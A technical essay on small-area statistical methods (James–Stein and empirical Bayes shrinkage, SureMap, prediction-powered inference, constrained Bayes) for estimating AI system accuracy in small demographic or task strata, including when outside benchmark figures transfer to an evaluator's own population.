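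The second test was less favourable to James–Stein. Khodak and colleagues sorted the speech recordings into 20 clusters by the words spoken, moved some recordings at random to make the clusters more alike, and treated each cluster as a client. SureMap cut the error of the direct estimates by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every cluster. James–Stein did substantially worse in clusters whose true values were far from those of the other clusters, as one would expect, because it borrows less when the outside figures don't fit. In that case, SureMap can fall back on borrowing between the client's own strata.

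In both tests, SureMap needed data from only one additional client to outperform every method that used a single client's data. On the speech data, the other multi-client methods needed at least five clients to do so. However, all the clients used the same AI system, metric and definitions of the strata, and published evaluations often differ in at least one of these.

### Why smoothing can help where margins cannot

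In the earlier example with four strata, the age gap in accuracy was 20 points larger for women than for men, with a standard error of about 14 points. External margins could not change this difference.

SureMap shrinks the estimated interaction between sex and age. Suppose $\tau_{\text{both}}$ is 3 points and the prior leaves the effects of sex and age free. The interaction is a difference involving four strata, so its prior variance is $4\times 3^2=36$, compared with a sampling variance of 200. SureMap keeps 36/236 of the observed 20-point interaction and reports about 3 points.

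The information behind this comes from the other strata. We can learn a fair amount about how large interactions usually are from 32 or 54 strata, but almost nothing from four. If most strata are close to what their separate attributes predict, a large departure in a stratum of six cases is probably noise.

For a tiny stratum, smoothing matters far more than the external margins do. For the six Hispanic women over 80, even perfect external margins would leave a standard error of about 15 points. If interactions have a standard deviation of 5 points and the evaluator knows the effects of race, age and sex exactly, smoothing reduces the typical error to about 4.8 points.

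Most of that gain comes from assuming that the system's accuracy for a group is close to what the group's separate attributes predict, which can be wrong for the group of interest. If the true accuracy for these women is 15 points below that prediction, the smoothed estimate keeps about 9% of the gap and makes the system look nearly 14 points better than it is. Its expected squared error is still slightly lower than the direct estimate's, because an estimate from six cases is so noisy. The direct estimate has the lower expected squared error only when the gap exceeds about 18 points.

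There is some evidence that interactions are often small. On the state census data, Khodak and colleagues compared versions of SureMap with different terms in the prior, all of which included the term for individual strata. Adding effects for single attributes helped a lot. Adding effects for pairs of attributes made the results slightly worse with one client and made no difference with many.

Herlihy and colleagues also looked for interactions in five commercial speech recognisers, using recordings of Black and white men and women. The true values weren't known, and they compared only structured regression and direct estimates. When they treated all 4,282 recordings as independent, they found a significant interaction between race and gender. But the recordings came from only 105 people, and when they first averaged the results for each person, the separate effects of race and gender were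 enough to explain the differences. This doesn't rule out an interaction, as they point out, but it shows how easily clustered test cases can produce a false one.

However, simulations by Miller and colleagues show the risk of using a model that leaves out large interactions. SureMap is safer than their simplest regression because its last term lets each stratum depart from the pattern. The data can override the prior in a stratum with hundreds of cases, but not in one with only six.

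### Using predictions for ungraded cases

Kawano and colleagues add another kind of outside information, which covers individual test cases. Their starting point is the Fay–Herriot model, which statisticians introduced in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places:

$$z_i\sim N(\theta_i,d_i),\qquad \theta_i=x_i'\beta+v_i,\qquad v_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The direct estimate $z_i$ varies around the true value $\theta_i$ with variance $d_i$. The true values vary with variance $\sigma^2$ around a regression, with coefficients $\beta$, on known features $x_i$ of each stratum. Given $\beta$ and $\sigma^2$, the shrinkage estimate lies the fraction $d_i/(d_i+\sigma^2)$ of the way from $z_i$ to the regression's prediction. This is empirical Bayes shrinkage with a regression target, and the estimator of Fogliato and colleagues is a more flexible version.

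Kawano and colleagues ran their main test on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of how thousands of language models answered the same benchmark questions. They evaluated Microsoft's phi-4 and used 34 task types, with 146 to 670 questions each, as strata. They drew 100 samples, each containing a tenth of the questions, or about 27 per task type. The outside information was each question's difficulty, measured as the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered it correctly. That group excluded phi-4 and its derivatives.

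The calculation uses question difficulty in two ways. If the sampled questions of some type are easier than the rest of that type, phi-4's score on them is probably too high, and a correction lowers it. This correction is a form of *prediction-powered inference*, which uses predictions for every case to improve an estimate based on a few graded ones. The regression that supplies the shrinkage target also uses the average difficulty of each task type. Kawano and colleagues call the combination prediction-powered smoothing. A final version adds a taxonomy so that the estimates for task types from the same benchmark share more information.

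| Method, adding one component at a time | Typical error | Squared error relative to direct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 8.2 points | 100% |
| Shrinkage toward the overall average | 8.0 points | 96% |
| Correction for the difficulty of the sampled questions | 7.2 points | 78% |
| Average difficulty of each task type in the target | 6.1 points | 55% |
| Taxonomy | 5.9 points | 53% |

Direct estimates from twice as many questions had a typical error of 5.6 points, and the full method was nearly as accurate. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time on average.

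Pooling alone worked well on the hospital data but hardly helped here, probably because accuracy differs much more between task types than between groups of patients. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points and the direct estimates have a standard error of 8, the best estimate lies only 14% of the way from the direct estimate to the common average. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it would lie 88% of the way. Pooling is therefore most useful when the groups hardly differ, and an evaluator who expects large differences needs a better target than the average.

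Weaker predictions were less useful. When Kawano and colleagues replaced difficulty with the answers of a single earlier model, the full method's typical error was 7.0 points with a small general-purpose model and 7.2 with a model specialized for mathematics. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which gives the predictions full weight, raised the error to more than 10 points with either model. A version that learns from the data how much weight to give the predictions avoided this increase.

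Kawano and colleagues also avoided the problem of zero variances by leaving a task type out of the results for any sample in which its answers were all right or all wrong. This affected fewer than one of the 34 task types on average, but it would happen much more often with six cases per stratum.

### Satisfaction with chatbots

Kawano and colleagues ran a second test on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 100. The strata were the 63 combinations of 21 language models and three types of conversation. A tenth of the ratings amounted to about 108 per stratum. The predictions came from GPT-5 nano, a small language model, which was used to predict the user's rating from every conversation at a cost of about six dollars.

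The direct estimates had a typical error of 2.5 points. The best smoothing method reduced this to 1.9 using only the guessed ratings. Adding facts about each response, such as its length, reduced it to 1.5, a 63% cut in squared error from the direct estimates. In the quarter of strata with the least precise direct estimates, the average width of the 95% intervals fell from 15 points to 7.

One of those facts was whether the user had chosen the response over its competitors. Users gave the responses they chose an average of 82 points and the others 54, so knowing the choice is close to having a second rating. A company whose chatbot shows one response at a time wouldn't have this information, so the result with guessed ratings alone is probably a better guide to what it could expect.

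Adding the extra facts to the guessed ratings also changed which version was more accurate, from the one with a taxonomy to the one without. An evaluator can't know in advance which version to use, so Kawano and colleagues also developed a cross-validation score for choosing between them from the sample.

### Better targets and unbiased alternatives

On the leaderboard data, difficulty was more useful in the shrinkage target than in the correction. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) explains why this can happen. Even a perfect predictor can't remove unpredictable noise, so a correction that keeps the estimate unbiased always leaves some error when there are few graded cases. The average prediction for a stratum doesn't have this limit, because it only has to be right on average and errors on individual cases can cancel out.

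When difficulty is used to predict phi-4's answers, the correlation between predictions and outcomes is 0.61, so the correction can cut the variance by at most 0.61², or 37%. For a stratum of six cases, this lowers the standard error from 16.3 points to 12.9. On the leaderboard the reduction was smaller, about 19%, probably because part of the correlation reflects differences between task types, which don't help within a single type.

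The method of Li and Ignatiadis first applies the correction within each stratum, then shrinks the result toward the stratum's average prediction. Like SureMap, it chooses the amount of shrinkage by minimising an unbiased estimate of the risk, but this estimate includes an extra term because the corrected estimate and its target depend on the same predictions. Li and Ignatiadis prove that this choice is optimal when there are very many strata. In their simulations and real-data experiments, the method had lower error than both classical estimates and prediction-powered inference alone.

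An evaluator who cares about one stratum may not want any shrinkage bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) describes a method that borrows information from other groups without this bias. The method uses graded cases from the other groups to learn how an AI judge's scores relate to human grades, then corrects the result with the target group's own graded cases. The intervals are valid for each group separately, at least in large samples, even if the groups have nothing in common.

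The drawback is a smaller gain. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that if data from the other groups only show that the judge's scores need shifting or rescaling, borrowing adds nothing in large samples, because that adjustment can already be estimated from the target group's own data. Borrowing helps only when the relationship between the judge's scores and human ratings is curved, for example when the judge barely distinguishes between good answers but separates bad ones well. In a study of whether language models answered election questions differently for different kinds of user, the relationship was curved, and the method substantially narrowed the intervals when there were few human ratings.

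Researchers already use shrinkage in evaluations where the true values are unknown. *DEPART* (2026) applies a hierarchical Bayesian model to multilingual benchmarks in which many combinations of language and benchmark have only one result. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) uses empirical Bayes to stabilize estimates for small groups of patients. These applications show that the methods are practical, but not how accurate the estimates are.

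### The missing test of coarse external figures

No published experiment seems to have tested external margins on AI data with known answers. *Data Integration for Estimating Subgroup-Specific Conditional Average Treatment Effects* uses simulated and clinical data, and SureMap's external figures cover every stratum.

The state census data would make such a test fairly easy. A researcher could treat one state as the evaluator, publish only the other states' accuracy separately by race, sex and age, and compare the resulting estimates with the known values for each stratum. She could also gradually add differences between the states to find when the outside figures stop helping.

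Theory suggests the gain would be modest. With 54 strata and 14 margins, of which 12 are independent, the plain James–Stein estimator can remove at most 10/54 of the total risk, or about 19%, when each stratum's squared error is divided by its variance. This would cut the typical error by roughly 10% at most. SureMap's 50% cut is much larger, though not strictly comparable, since it weights all strata equally and also includes internal borrowing. The smallest strata, where SureMap tends to help most, would usually gain least from margins.

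A combined method looks more promising. External margins could improve the estimated effects of single attributes, while a prior like SureMap's shrinks the interactions using the evaluator's own strata. Adding the margins to SureMap as extra observations, each with its own standard error, would be a small change to the mathematics. The James–Stein guarantee would no longer hold, though, so the researcher would need to test the method with both accurate and inaccurate margins.

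## Whether outside figures match the evaluator's own population

The James–Stein guarantee holds however wrong the outside figures are, but the estimator reduces error only slightly unless those figures are close to the evaluator's own true margins. The outside figures can be far off even when the system's performance on each stratum is the same in both populations.

### Different mixes of people

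Suppose a system is right for 95% of younger women and 75% of older women, both in an outside evaluation and among the evaluator's own users. If 80% of the women in the outside evaluation are younger, its figure for women is 91%. If only 40% of the women among the evaluator's users are younger, the true figure for those women is 83%. The 8-point gap comes entirely from the difference in age mix.

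If she forces her estimates to match the 91% and has no other outside figures, the method adds 8 points to both strata on average (assuming equal variance per case). This gives 103% for younger women and 83% for older women. James–Stein shrinkage moves the estimates in the same wrong direction, but only part of the way.

In this example, the usual assumption that people with the same attributes respond alike in both populations holds exactly, but compatibility fails. Compatibility is therefore not a weaker condition than that assumption in general, although *Data Integration for Estimating Subgroup-Specific Conditional Average Treatment Effects* describes it as one.

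To convert the 91% to her own mix, the evaluator would need the outside accuracy for younger and older women separately, which nobody published. The 91% could come from 100% for younger women and 55% for older women, which would give 73% for her mix, or from 88.75% and 100%, which would give 95.5%. She could fill the gap with her own estimates for the two strata, but then the outside figure would depend on her data, and the theorem requires it to be independent.

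The evaluator can avoid this problem if the outside evaluator publishes how many cases fell into each stratum. She can then keep the 91% and change the constraint, so that 80% of the younger women's accuracy plus 20% of the older women's has to equal 91%. The true values satisfy this exactly. With 40 younger and 60 older women in her own test set, the correction moves the younger women's estimate six times as far as the older women's. This is sensible because the outside figure is mostly about younger women. The James–Stein guarantee still applies, since the outside mix doesn't depend on her results. If she has only separate totals by sex and by age, she has to assume that the outside evaluation had the same age mix for men and women.

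*Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will come back within 72 hours. Its accuracy was 76% overall, but it was 84% for patients aged 18 to 40, 80% for those aged 41 to 65 and 66% for those over 65, who made up 41% of the patients. If accuracy within each age group stayed the same, overall accuracy would be about 80% at a hospital where 15% of patients are over 65 and about 73% at one where 60% are.

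The mix can also differ in ways that no demographic table would show. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) tested a model at five outside hospitals and split each hospital's patients by whether they resembled the patients in the development data. At every hospital, the model did markedly worse on the patients who did not. These patients were a substantial share of the total at three hospitals and a small share at the other two, so the usual single performance figure for each hospital averaged the two groups in different proportions.

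### Different tests

Often the system really does perform differently in the two evaluations. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a shop that counts customers with a wall-mounted camera. Results from well-lit photographs taken from the front would be a poor guide to how well the system works there. Poor lighting affects face detection more for people with darker skin, so the change of setting would alter the gaps between groups as well as overall performance.

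An outside evaluation of a language model can also be a poor match if it used an earlier model, another language, a different prompt, or a version with access to search. In the leaderboard data that Kawano and colleagues used, a small model specialised for mathematics did well on the mathematics tasks and poorly on following instructions, so its results were a more reliable guide to another model's on some tasks than on others.

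Graders also differ between evaluations. When Kawano and colleagues had a language model guess users' ratings of chatbot responses, its guesses for the responses users chose and those they rejected differed by about 5 points, while the users' own ratings differed by about 28. An evaluator who collects ratings from users therefore shouldn't expect her margins to match those from an AI judge. Medical datasets have the same problem. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* notes that the creators of two widely used chest X-ray collections defined and carried out their labelling separately.

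If the outside test were harder by the same amount for everyone, the evaluator could borrow the differences between groups and ignore the levels. She would then have one fewer independent margin, and in the earlier example with 40 strata, the largest possible saving for the plain James–Stein estimator would drop from 17.5% to 15%. That loss is small, but the precaution works only if the differences between groups carry over to her own population.

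### How cases are selected

Two evaluations of the same system on the same users can disagree if someone chose the cases in a way that depends on the results. In the PRISM test described earlier, Kawano and colleagues were 0.54 times as likely to sample a response that users had chosen as one they had rejected. Users had rated the chosen responses much higher, so the sample average is 3 to 4 points too low if between a third and a half of all responses were chosen.

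In a sample of 5% of the responses, a correlation of only about 0.03 between a response's rating and whether it was in the sample was enough to produce this bias. Kawano and colleagues compare the bias to that of a typical online opt-in survey.

A larger sample leaves the bias unchanged and narrows the interval around the wrong value. At about 108 ratings per stratum, the standard error was roughly 2.5 points. With a bias of 3.5 points, a 95% interval would contain the true value about 70% of the time. Doubling the number of ratings would lower that to about 45%. Adding an AI judge's predictions doesn't help, because the evaluator would be correcting them with the same biased sample.

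Sampling bias is particularly bad for James–Stein shrinkage when the biased sample is the evaluator's own. Suppose she grades mostly complaints, while the outside figures come from a proper random sample. The two disagree, so the formula gives more weight to her own estimates, even though they are the biased ones. As her sample grows, that weight approaches 100%. The James–Stein theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the direct estimates are unbiased.

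Selection can also create a gap between groups. Suppose the system is right for 80% of both younger and older users. Among younger users, a wrong answer is twice as likely as a right one to reach the grader, because they complain more. Among older users, the two are equally likely to reach the grader. The measured accuracy is then 67% for younger users and 80% for older ones.

Kawano and colleagues point out that an evaluator can't check the selection process from the graded cases alone. They recommend random sampling with known probabilities, and suggest combining such a sample with the large collections of flagged conversations that deployed systems generate.

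### Which metrics carry over

How much a metric changes between populations depends on the metric and on how the populations differ. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this for systems that predict a yes-or-no outcome from a person's features. The paper compares groups within one population, but the same reasoning applies to two populations.

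Suppose two groups have different mixes of features, but people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in either group. A model that ignores group membership then performs equally well in both groups on people with the same features, so reweighting one group's cases to match the other's mix of features removes the difference in performance.

Suppose an illness is more common in one group but looks the same in both. A model that ignores group membership has the same *sensitivity* (the share of ill people it flags) and *specificity* (the share of healthy people it clears) in each group, but its accuracy can still differ a lot. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, accuracy is 72% where a tenth of people are ill and 80% where half are. The share of flagged people who are ill rises from 25% to 75%. An evaluator should therefore borrow sensitivity and specificity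 and calculate the rest from the rate of illness in her own population. But she then has to split her cases by outcome, and a stratum of six people may contain only one who is ill.

Neither adjustment is enough if the same features indicate a different risk in each group, or if the same illness looks different from one group to another. In all of these settings, even the best possible model may perform better on average in some groups than in others.

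In the emergency data, whether an outside figure is usable can depend on the metric. The model caught between 80% and 83% of returning patients in each age group, so a hospital with an older population could reasonably borrow that figure. But the reported results imply that the model wrongly flagged 16% of patients who did not return in the youngest group and 39% in the oldest, so a borrowed accuracy or false-alarm rate would be badly off for that hospital.

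When selection depends only on people's features or group, the best model for each group stays calibrated in the full population, meaning that 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk have the outcome, though average accuracy can still change. When selection depends on the outcome alone, calibration fails in the same way for every group. When it depends on both the outcome and the group, as with the younger users' complaints, the errors can differ between groups.

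Pfohl and colleagues tried their adjustments on two prediction tasks from Californian census data. Differences in features explained more of the performance differences between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance. So even within one survey, the right adjustment depends on the task. They could check this because they had every person's record, which an evaluator with only published margins lacks. They also warn that a poorly fitted model can pass such checks.

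Constrained estimation also requires each margin to be a weighted average of its strata. Accuracy meets this requirement, and so does sensitivity if the weights are the numbers of ill people. The AUC doesn't, because it also compares patients from different groups. When researchers tested the heart-condition model from *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* at a second hospital, the overall AUC was 0.762, but no age group had an AUC above 0.752 and neither sex had one above 0.758. A weighted average can't exceed all of its parts, so an evaluator can't use published AUCs as margins in this method.

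### Measured differences between sites

Most of the direct evidence on whether results by group carry over to another population comes from medical AI. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 12,024 American cases to recognise skin conditions from photographs. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points on new American cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

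The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Even after adjustment for age and sex, three of the 27 categories of condition differed significantly in frequency. The photographs differed too. Because all of these differed at once, no single adjustment of the kind Pfohl and colleagues describe would have been enough.

Schrouff and colleagues also found that gaps can reverse without changing size. They trained a model to predict which patients in general intensive care units would stay more than three days, then tested it in the same hospital's cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both kinds of unit, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse served in the general units and among the better served in the cardiac ones. An evaluator who compared only the size of the age gap would have thought the results carried over. The gap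 between the sexes grew from 1 point to 2.7.

Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared thousands of chest X-ray models in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Models that performed well overall on data from the hospital where they were trained also tended to perform well elsewhere. Small gaps between groups at the training hospital were a much less reliable guide to small gaps elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, five had a negative correlation between a model's gap at the training hospital and its gap elsewhere, and three had only a weak positive one. The correlation was 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for gaps by sex and race together in detecting a collapsed lung. These correlations compare models with each other, so they don't measure how far any one model's gaps moved, but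 they do make it risky to assume that gaps between groups will carry over to a new population when overall performance doesn't.

A later chest X-ray study matters to evaluators whose outside figures are for an earlier version of their system. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) added synthetic images to a model's early training. The gap between groups hardly changed on data like the training data, but it shrank by an average of 16% on outside datasets. On one of these it fell from 0.051 to 0.038, although the two confidence intervals overlap heavily. An evaluator who tested both versions only on data like the training data would have missed any such change.

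In a more encouraging case, the heart-condition model did best for men and for people aged 65 and over at both hospitals. But constrained estimation uses the values themselves, so a similar ordering of groups isn't enough. It's also hard to say how typical these results are. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, found that studies don't report performance drops at outside sites in a standard form, so there is no good average to quote. None of these studies is about chatbots, whose margins might be more or less stable.

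An evaluator could still use a rough figure for how much margins vary between sites. Dempsey and Taylor's version of the estimator allows for noise in the outside figures, and she could add the variance between sites to that noise. If a margin typically differs by 5 points between sites, an outside figure is worth about 64 of her own test cases at an accuracy of 80%, even if it rests on a million cases. It would get a weight of only 9% against the 620 women over 80 in the diabetes data. If the typical difference were 2 points, it would be worth 400 cases and get a weight of 39%. Evaluations at many sites could show how much margins vary. According to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, some recent studies of heart-monitoring models used 10 or 11 outside datasets. SureMap estimates the variation from its clients' results, but it needs figures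 for every stratum.

### What a test of the margins can detect

The evaluator can compare her own margins with the outside ones and reject equality if they are too far apart, but she can't confirm equality, because a small sample is consistent with many different margins. *Data Integration for Estimating Subgroup-Specific Conditional Average Treatment Effects* calls compatibility "not testable with observed data", which is too strong if it means that the data can't count against compatibility.

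The table gives the chance that a standard 5% test detects a mismatch in one margin, if the true accuracy is near 80% and the outside figure has no noise of its own:

| True mismatch | 50 internal cases | 200 internal cases | 800 internal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 11% | 29% | 81% |
| 8 points | 29% | 81% | almost 100% |

The 8-point mismatch from the composition example would thus usually go unnoticed in a margin with 50 cases. Testing all the margins together helps only somewhat. In the earlier example with 40 strata and 1,000 cases, a joint test of the nine independent margins would have about a 56% chance of detecting outside figures that are all 4 points too high.

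James–Stein shrinkage works better than one might expect from these numbers, because it doesn't require a yes-or-no answer about whether the outside figures match. If the outside figures in that example were exactly right, the plain estimator would typically move 84% of the way to the constrained estimates. With the 4-point mismatch, it would typically move about 39%. An evaluator who knew the size of the mismatch would choose 47%, so the estimator gets fairly close without that information.

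Comparing margins cannot reveal a flaw that both evaluations share. If both evaluators grade mostly complaints, their margins may agree closely and be wrong by the same amount.

Schrouff and colleagues developed a test that can help explain a known mismatch. It checks separately whether the people, the outcomes or the inputs have changed, after adjusting each for its causes. When they applied it to random halves of the same data, it gave false alarms at about the expected rate of 5%, though less consistently in small samples. The test requires individual records from both places.

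An evaluator who has only published margins must rely mostly on documentation of which version of the system the outside evaluator tested, which prompts and graders they used, and how they chose the cases. She should decide which figures to exclude on those grounds before she looks at her own results, so that the figures she keeps stay independent of her data.

### One weight for every margin

The estimator applies the same weight to every margin, so a mismatch on one attribute also reduces the benefit from the others. In the same 40 strata (two sexes, five age bands and four languages), suppose the outside figures for sex and age are right, but the figure for one language, spoken by a fifth of the users, is 12 points too low and the other three are 3 points too high. The plain James–Stein estimator then lowers total risk by only about 4%, instead of 17.5%.

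The evaluator can limit this damage by splitting the estimates into two blocks and shrinking each separately, much as Stein suggested for large collections of estimates. One block contains the six independent figures for overall accuracy and the differences by sex and age, and the other contains the three for differences between languages. If the attributes are independent among the test cases and the variance per case is the same everywhere, each block is a separate James–Stein problem, and the guarantee holds for both.

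| Method | Reduction in total risk if all figures are right | Reduction if the language figures are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One weight for all margins | 17.5% | 4% |
| Separate weight for language | 12.5% | 10% |
| No language figures | 10% | 10% |

Separate weights increase risk when all the figures are right, because the evaluator has to estimate how far to trust each block's figures, which adds two units of risk per block. The blocks also can't be made much finer, because each needs at least three independent figures, so sex can't have its own block. As with exclusions, the evaluator has to choose the blocks before seeing how well each attribute matches.

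The empirical Bayes estimator in *Data Integration for Estimating Subgroup-Specific Conditional Average Treatment Effects* replaces the single weight with a matrix, which lets the estimates move by different fractions in different directions. In the simulation, it gained less than James–Stein when the margins matched. It also borrowed less in the weight-loss trial with STEP 1 as the outside source, giving the direct estimates a weight of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for James–Stein. The dominance theorem doesn't cover this estimator. Its flexibility should be most useful when one attribute matches and another doesn't, but the simulation didn't include that case.

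## Whether the shrunken figures can be acted on

Evaluators usually want stratum estimates to help them judge which users the system serves worst, how large the gaps between groups are, and whether to release the system. Even when the outside figures match well, a lower total squared error doesn't guarantee a better answer to any of these questions.

### Gaps between groups

A shrunken estimate is roughly an average of the true values that fit the data, and such averages vary less than the true values. Suppose the true accuracies of 20 strata are normally distributed around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each direct estimate has a standard error of 5 points. An evaluator who knows this distribution should move every estimate halfway to 80%. The gap between the highest and lowest true accuracies averages 19 points. The same gap averages 26 points for the direct estimates, because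 noise spreads them out, and 13 points for the shrunken estimates.

Khodak and colleagues, who developed SureMap, warn that its estimates are biased toward smaller disparities, which can make a system look fairer than it is. They advise evaluators to look at the intervals too.

Plain shrinkage toward external margins doesn't have this problem if the margins are correct. It doesn't change interactions and removes only some of the noise (7 of 40 units in the earlier 40-stratum example), so the estimates still vary more than the true values. It understates a gap only when the outside population has a smaller one.

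In 1984 the statistician Thomas Louis proposed a correction, now known as constrained Bayes, which spreads the shrunken estimates out again until their variance matches the estimated variance of the true values. In the 20-stratum example, each estimate keeps 71% of its distance from 80% instead of 50%:

| | True values | Direct | Shrunken | Constrained Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between highest and lowest | 19 points | 26 | 13 | 19 |
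| Average of the lowest figure | 70.7% | 66.8% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| Chance that at least one is below 70% | 37% | 81% | 5% | 37% |
| Expected squared error per stratum | – | 25 | 12.5 | 14.6 |

Constrained Bayes estimates have the right spread and lose only a little accuracy. But the lowest of them describes the stratum that is truly worst, which is often not the one that looks worst. The stratum that looks worst has a true accuracy of 73.4% on average, which matches its shrunken estimate. An evaluator should therefore use the shrunken estimate to describe a particular group and the constrained Bayes estimates to describe how unequal the groups are.

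The correction works less well when strata differ greatly in size, because it stretches every estimate by the same factor. The estimate for a stratum with 600 cases hardly shrank, so stretching it exaggerates its distance from the average.

Publishing only shrunken figures also causes problems for anyone who analyses them further. *On the importance of avoiding shortcuts in applying cognitive models* describes this problem in psychology, where researchers put each participant's estimate from a hierarchical model into an ordinary test, which then underestimates how much people vary. In the 20-stratum example, the shrunken estimates have half the variance of the true values. Another evaluator who used them as outside figures would also import the outside information the first evaluator had used. It is safer to publish the direct estimate, the shrunken estimate and the number of cases for every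 stratum.

### Finding the worst-served group

Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the strata if they are all the same size and have the same target, but it does when their sizes differ. Direct estimates tend to put the smallest strata at both ends of the ranking because their estimates are the noisiest. Shrinkage moves these strata toward the middle.

Suppose true accuracies again vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The system gets three of six cases right in one stratum and 74% of 600 cases right in another. The direct estimates, 50% and 74%, make the small stratum look far worse. The shrunken estimates are 77.4% and 74.6%, so the large stratum now looks worse, and there is about a 71% chance that it is. But the small stratum has about a 6% chance of a true accuracy below 70%, compared with about 0.2% for the large one. An evaluator looking for serious failures should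 therefore investigate the small stratum first, even though its shrunken estimate is higher.

Every stratum's shrunken accuracy can be above a safety threshold even when at least one true accuracy is probably below it. Morris's estimates of the baseball player Ty Cobb's true batting ability in each of 24 seasons show a similar pattern. Cobb hit above .400 in three seasons, but all 24 shrunken estimates were below .400, and no season had more than a 34% chance of a true ability that high. If the seasons' probabilities are independent, the chance that his true ability was that high in at least one season was about 88%.

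In 1998 Shen and Louis published a method that aims for good individual estimates, a realistic spread and good ranks at once. It calculates each stratum's expected rank and estimates the distribution of true values, then assigns values from that distribution to the strata in order of expected rank, from lowest to highest. This is a sensible choice for a published league table, but it doesn't solve the problem of the six-case stratum, because a stratum about which little is known gets an expected rank near the middle.

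There is also a good argument for acting on ordinary shrunken estimates. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) considers how to select a fixed number of units so that their average true value is as high as possible. The best rule is to take the units with the highest posterior means, which are the shrunken estimates one would calculate if the distribution of true values were known. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator who can fix the system for only five groups and wants the five with the lowest average accuracy. Chen proves that an estimator with nearly the lowest possible squared error is also nearly optimal for this kind of selection.

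That argument depends on the losses being proportional to the true values and on the assumed distribution being right. The evaluator who withdraws a system from any group with a measured accuracy below 70% would often make the wrong decision using direct estimates from six cases. With the shrunken estimates above, she would never withdraw a system, because even six wrong answers out of six give an estimate of 73%. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of only 5 points, this is seldom a mistake, since only about 2% of groups are below 70%, but her decision then rests almost entirely on the assumed distribution rather than on the six cases.

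### When small groups are also the worst served

Standard empirical Bayes assumes that the precision of an estimate is unrelated to the true value, an assumption Chen calls *prior independence*. This is doubtful for AI systems, because a group with few test cases may also have contributed little training data, and the system may serve it badly for that reason.

Suppose ten strata have six cases each and a true accuracy of 70%, and ten others have 600 cases each and a true accuracy of 85%. Overall accuracy is then about 85%, because nearly all the cases are in the large strata. If the evaluator shrinks toward that figure with the same 5-point spread as before, the estimates for the small strata average 84%, so the badly served groups all look almost as well served as the rest.

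Chen's own data, from the Opportunity Atlas, have the opposite pattern. The Atlas estimates how well children from low-income families in each US neighbourhood do as adults. Neighbourhoods with few such children have noisier estimates but tend to have better outcomes, so standard shrinkage pulls their estimates down too far. For a few of the 15 measures Chen studied, choosing neighbourhoods by their shrunken estimates gave worse results on average than choosing them by the raw ones. For the measure that an actual housing programme used, the link between noise and outcomes was mild, and standard shrinkage still helped.

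The remedy is to let the target depend on precision. In its simplest form, Chen's estimator is

$$\hat\theta_i=\frac{s_0^2(\sigma_i)\,X_i+\sigma_i^2\,m_0(\sigma_i)}{s_0^2(\sigma_i)+\sigma_i^2}$$

where $X_i$ is the direct estimate and $\sigma_i$ its standard error. The functions $m_0$ and $s_0$ give the mean and standard deviation of the true values among units with that standard error, and a regression estimates both from the data. The full method, called CLOSE, also estimates the shape of the distribution. In simulations based on the Atlas, CLOSE achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error for every measure. Standard shrinkage achieved 70% on average and only 40% for some measures. When Chen used real data to select neighbourhoods, switching from standard shrinkage to CLOSE typically helped about three times as much as switching from raw estimates to standard shrinkage.

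The Atlas covers thousands of neighbourhoods, whereas an evaluator with 32 strata has too few to estimate two flexible functions. She can still give small and large strata separate targets. In the example with 20 strata, the ten small ones have 60 cases between them, so their average accuracy has a standard error of about 6 points. That is precise enough to suggest that their average accuracy is below 85%, although no single stratum has enough cases to show it.

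With right-or-wrong scores, she should model accuracy as a function of the number of cases rather than of the estimated standard error, because the standard error itself depends on accuracy. Even if every stratum had 25 cases, the standard error would be about 10 points at 60% accuracy and about 4 points at 95%.

There is some evidence that this pattern occurs in AI evaluation. In the chatbot ratings that Kawano and colleagues studied, the strata with the fewest ratings also had the lowest satisfaction. They present this as an advantage for smoothing, which improves precision where monitoring may matter most. Their targets came from predicted ratings and facts about each stratum's responses, so the targets could be low where satisfaction was low. With a single common target, the same smoothing would have made those strata look better than they were.

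### What an interval can promise

An interval around a shrunken estimate has to allow for bias as well as noise, and the evaluator doesn't know the bias in any particular stratum. The usual empirical Bayes interval assumes that the true values are normally distributed around their targets. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, show that if this assumption is wrong, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval can drop to 74%. Coverage falls by less than 5 percentage points if the direct estimate keeps at least 30% of the weight. With six cases and a 5-point spread, the direct estimate keeps only 9%, so that limit doesn't apply to the smallest strata.

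Their robust interval is centred on the same shrunken estimate but is wider. Let $b$ be a stratum's bias divided by the standard error of its shrunken estimate. If the interval extends $\chi$ of these standard errors on either side, it misses the true value with probability

$$\Phi(-\chi-b)+\Phi(-\chi+b)$$

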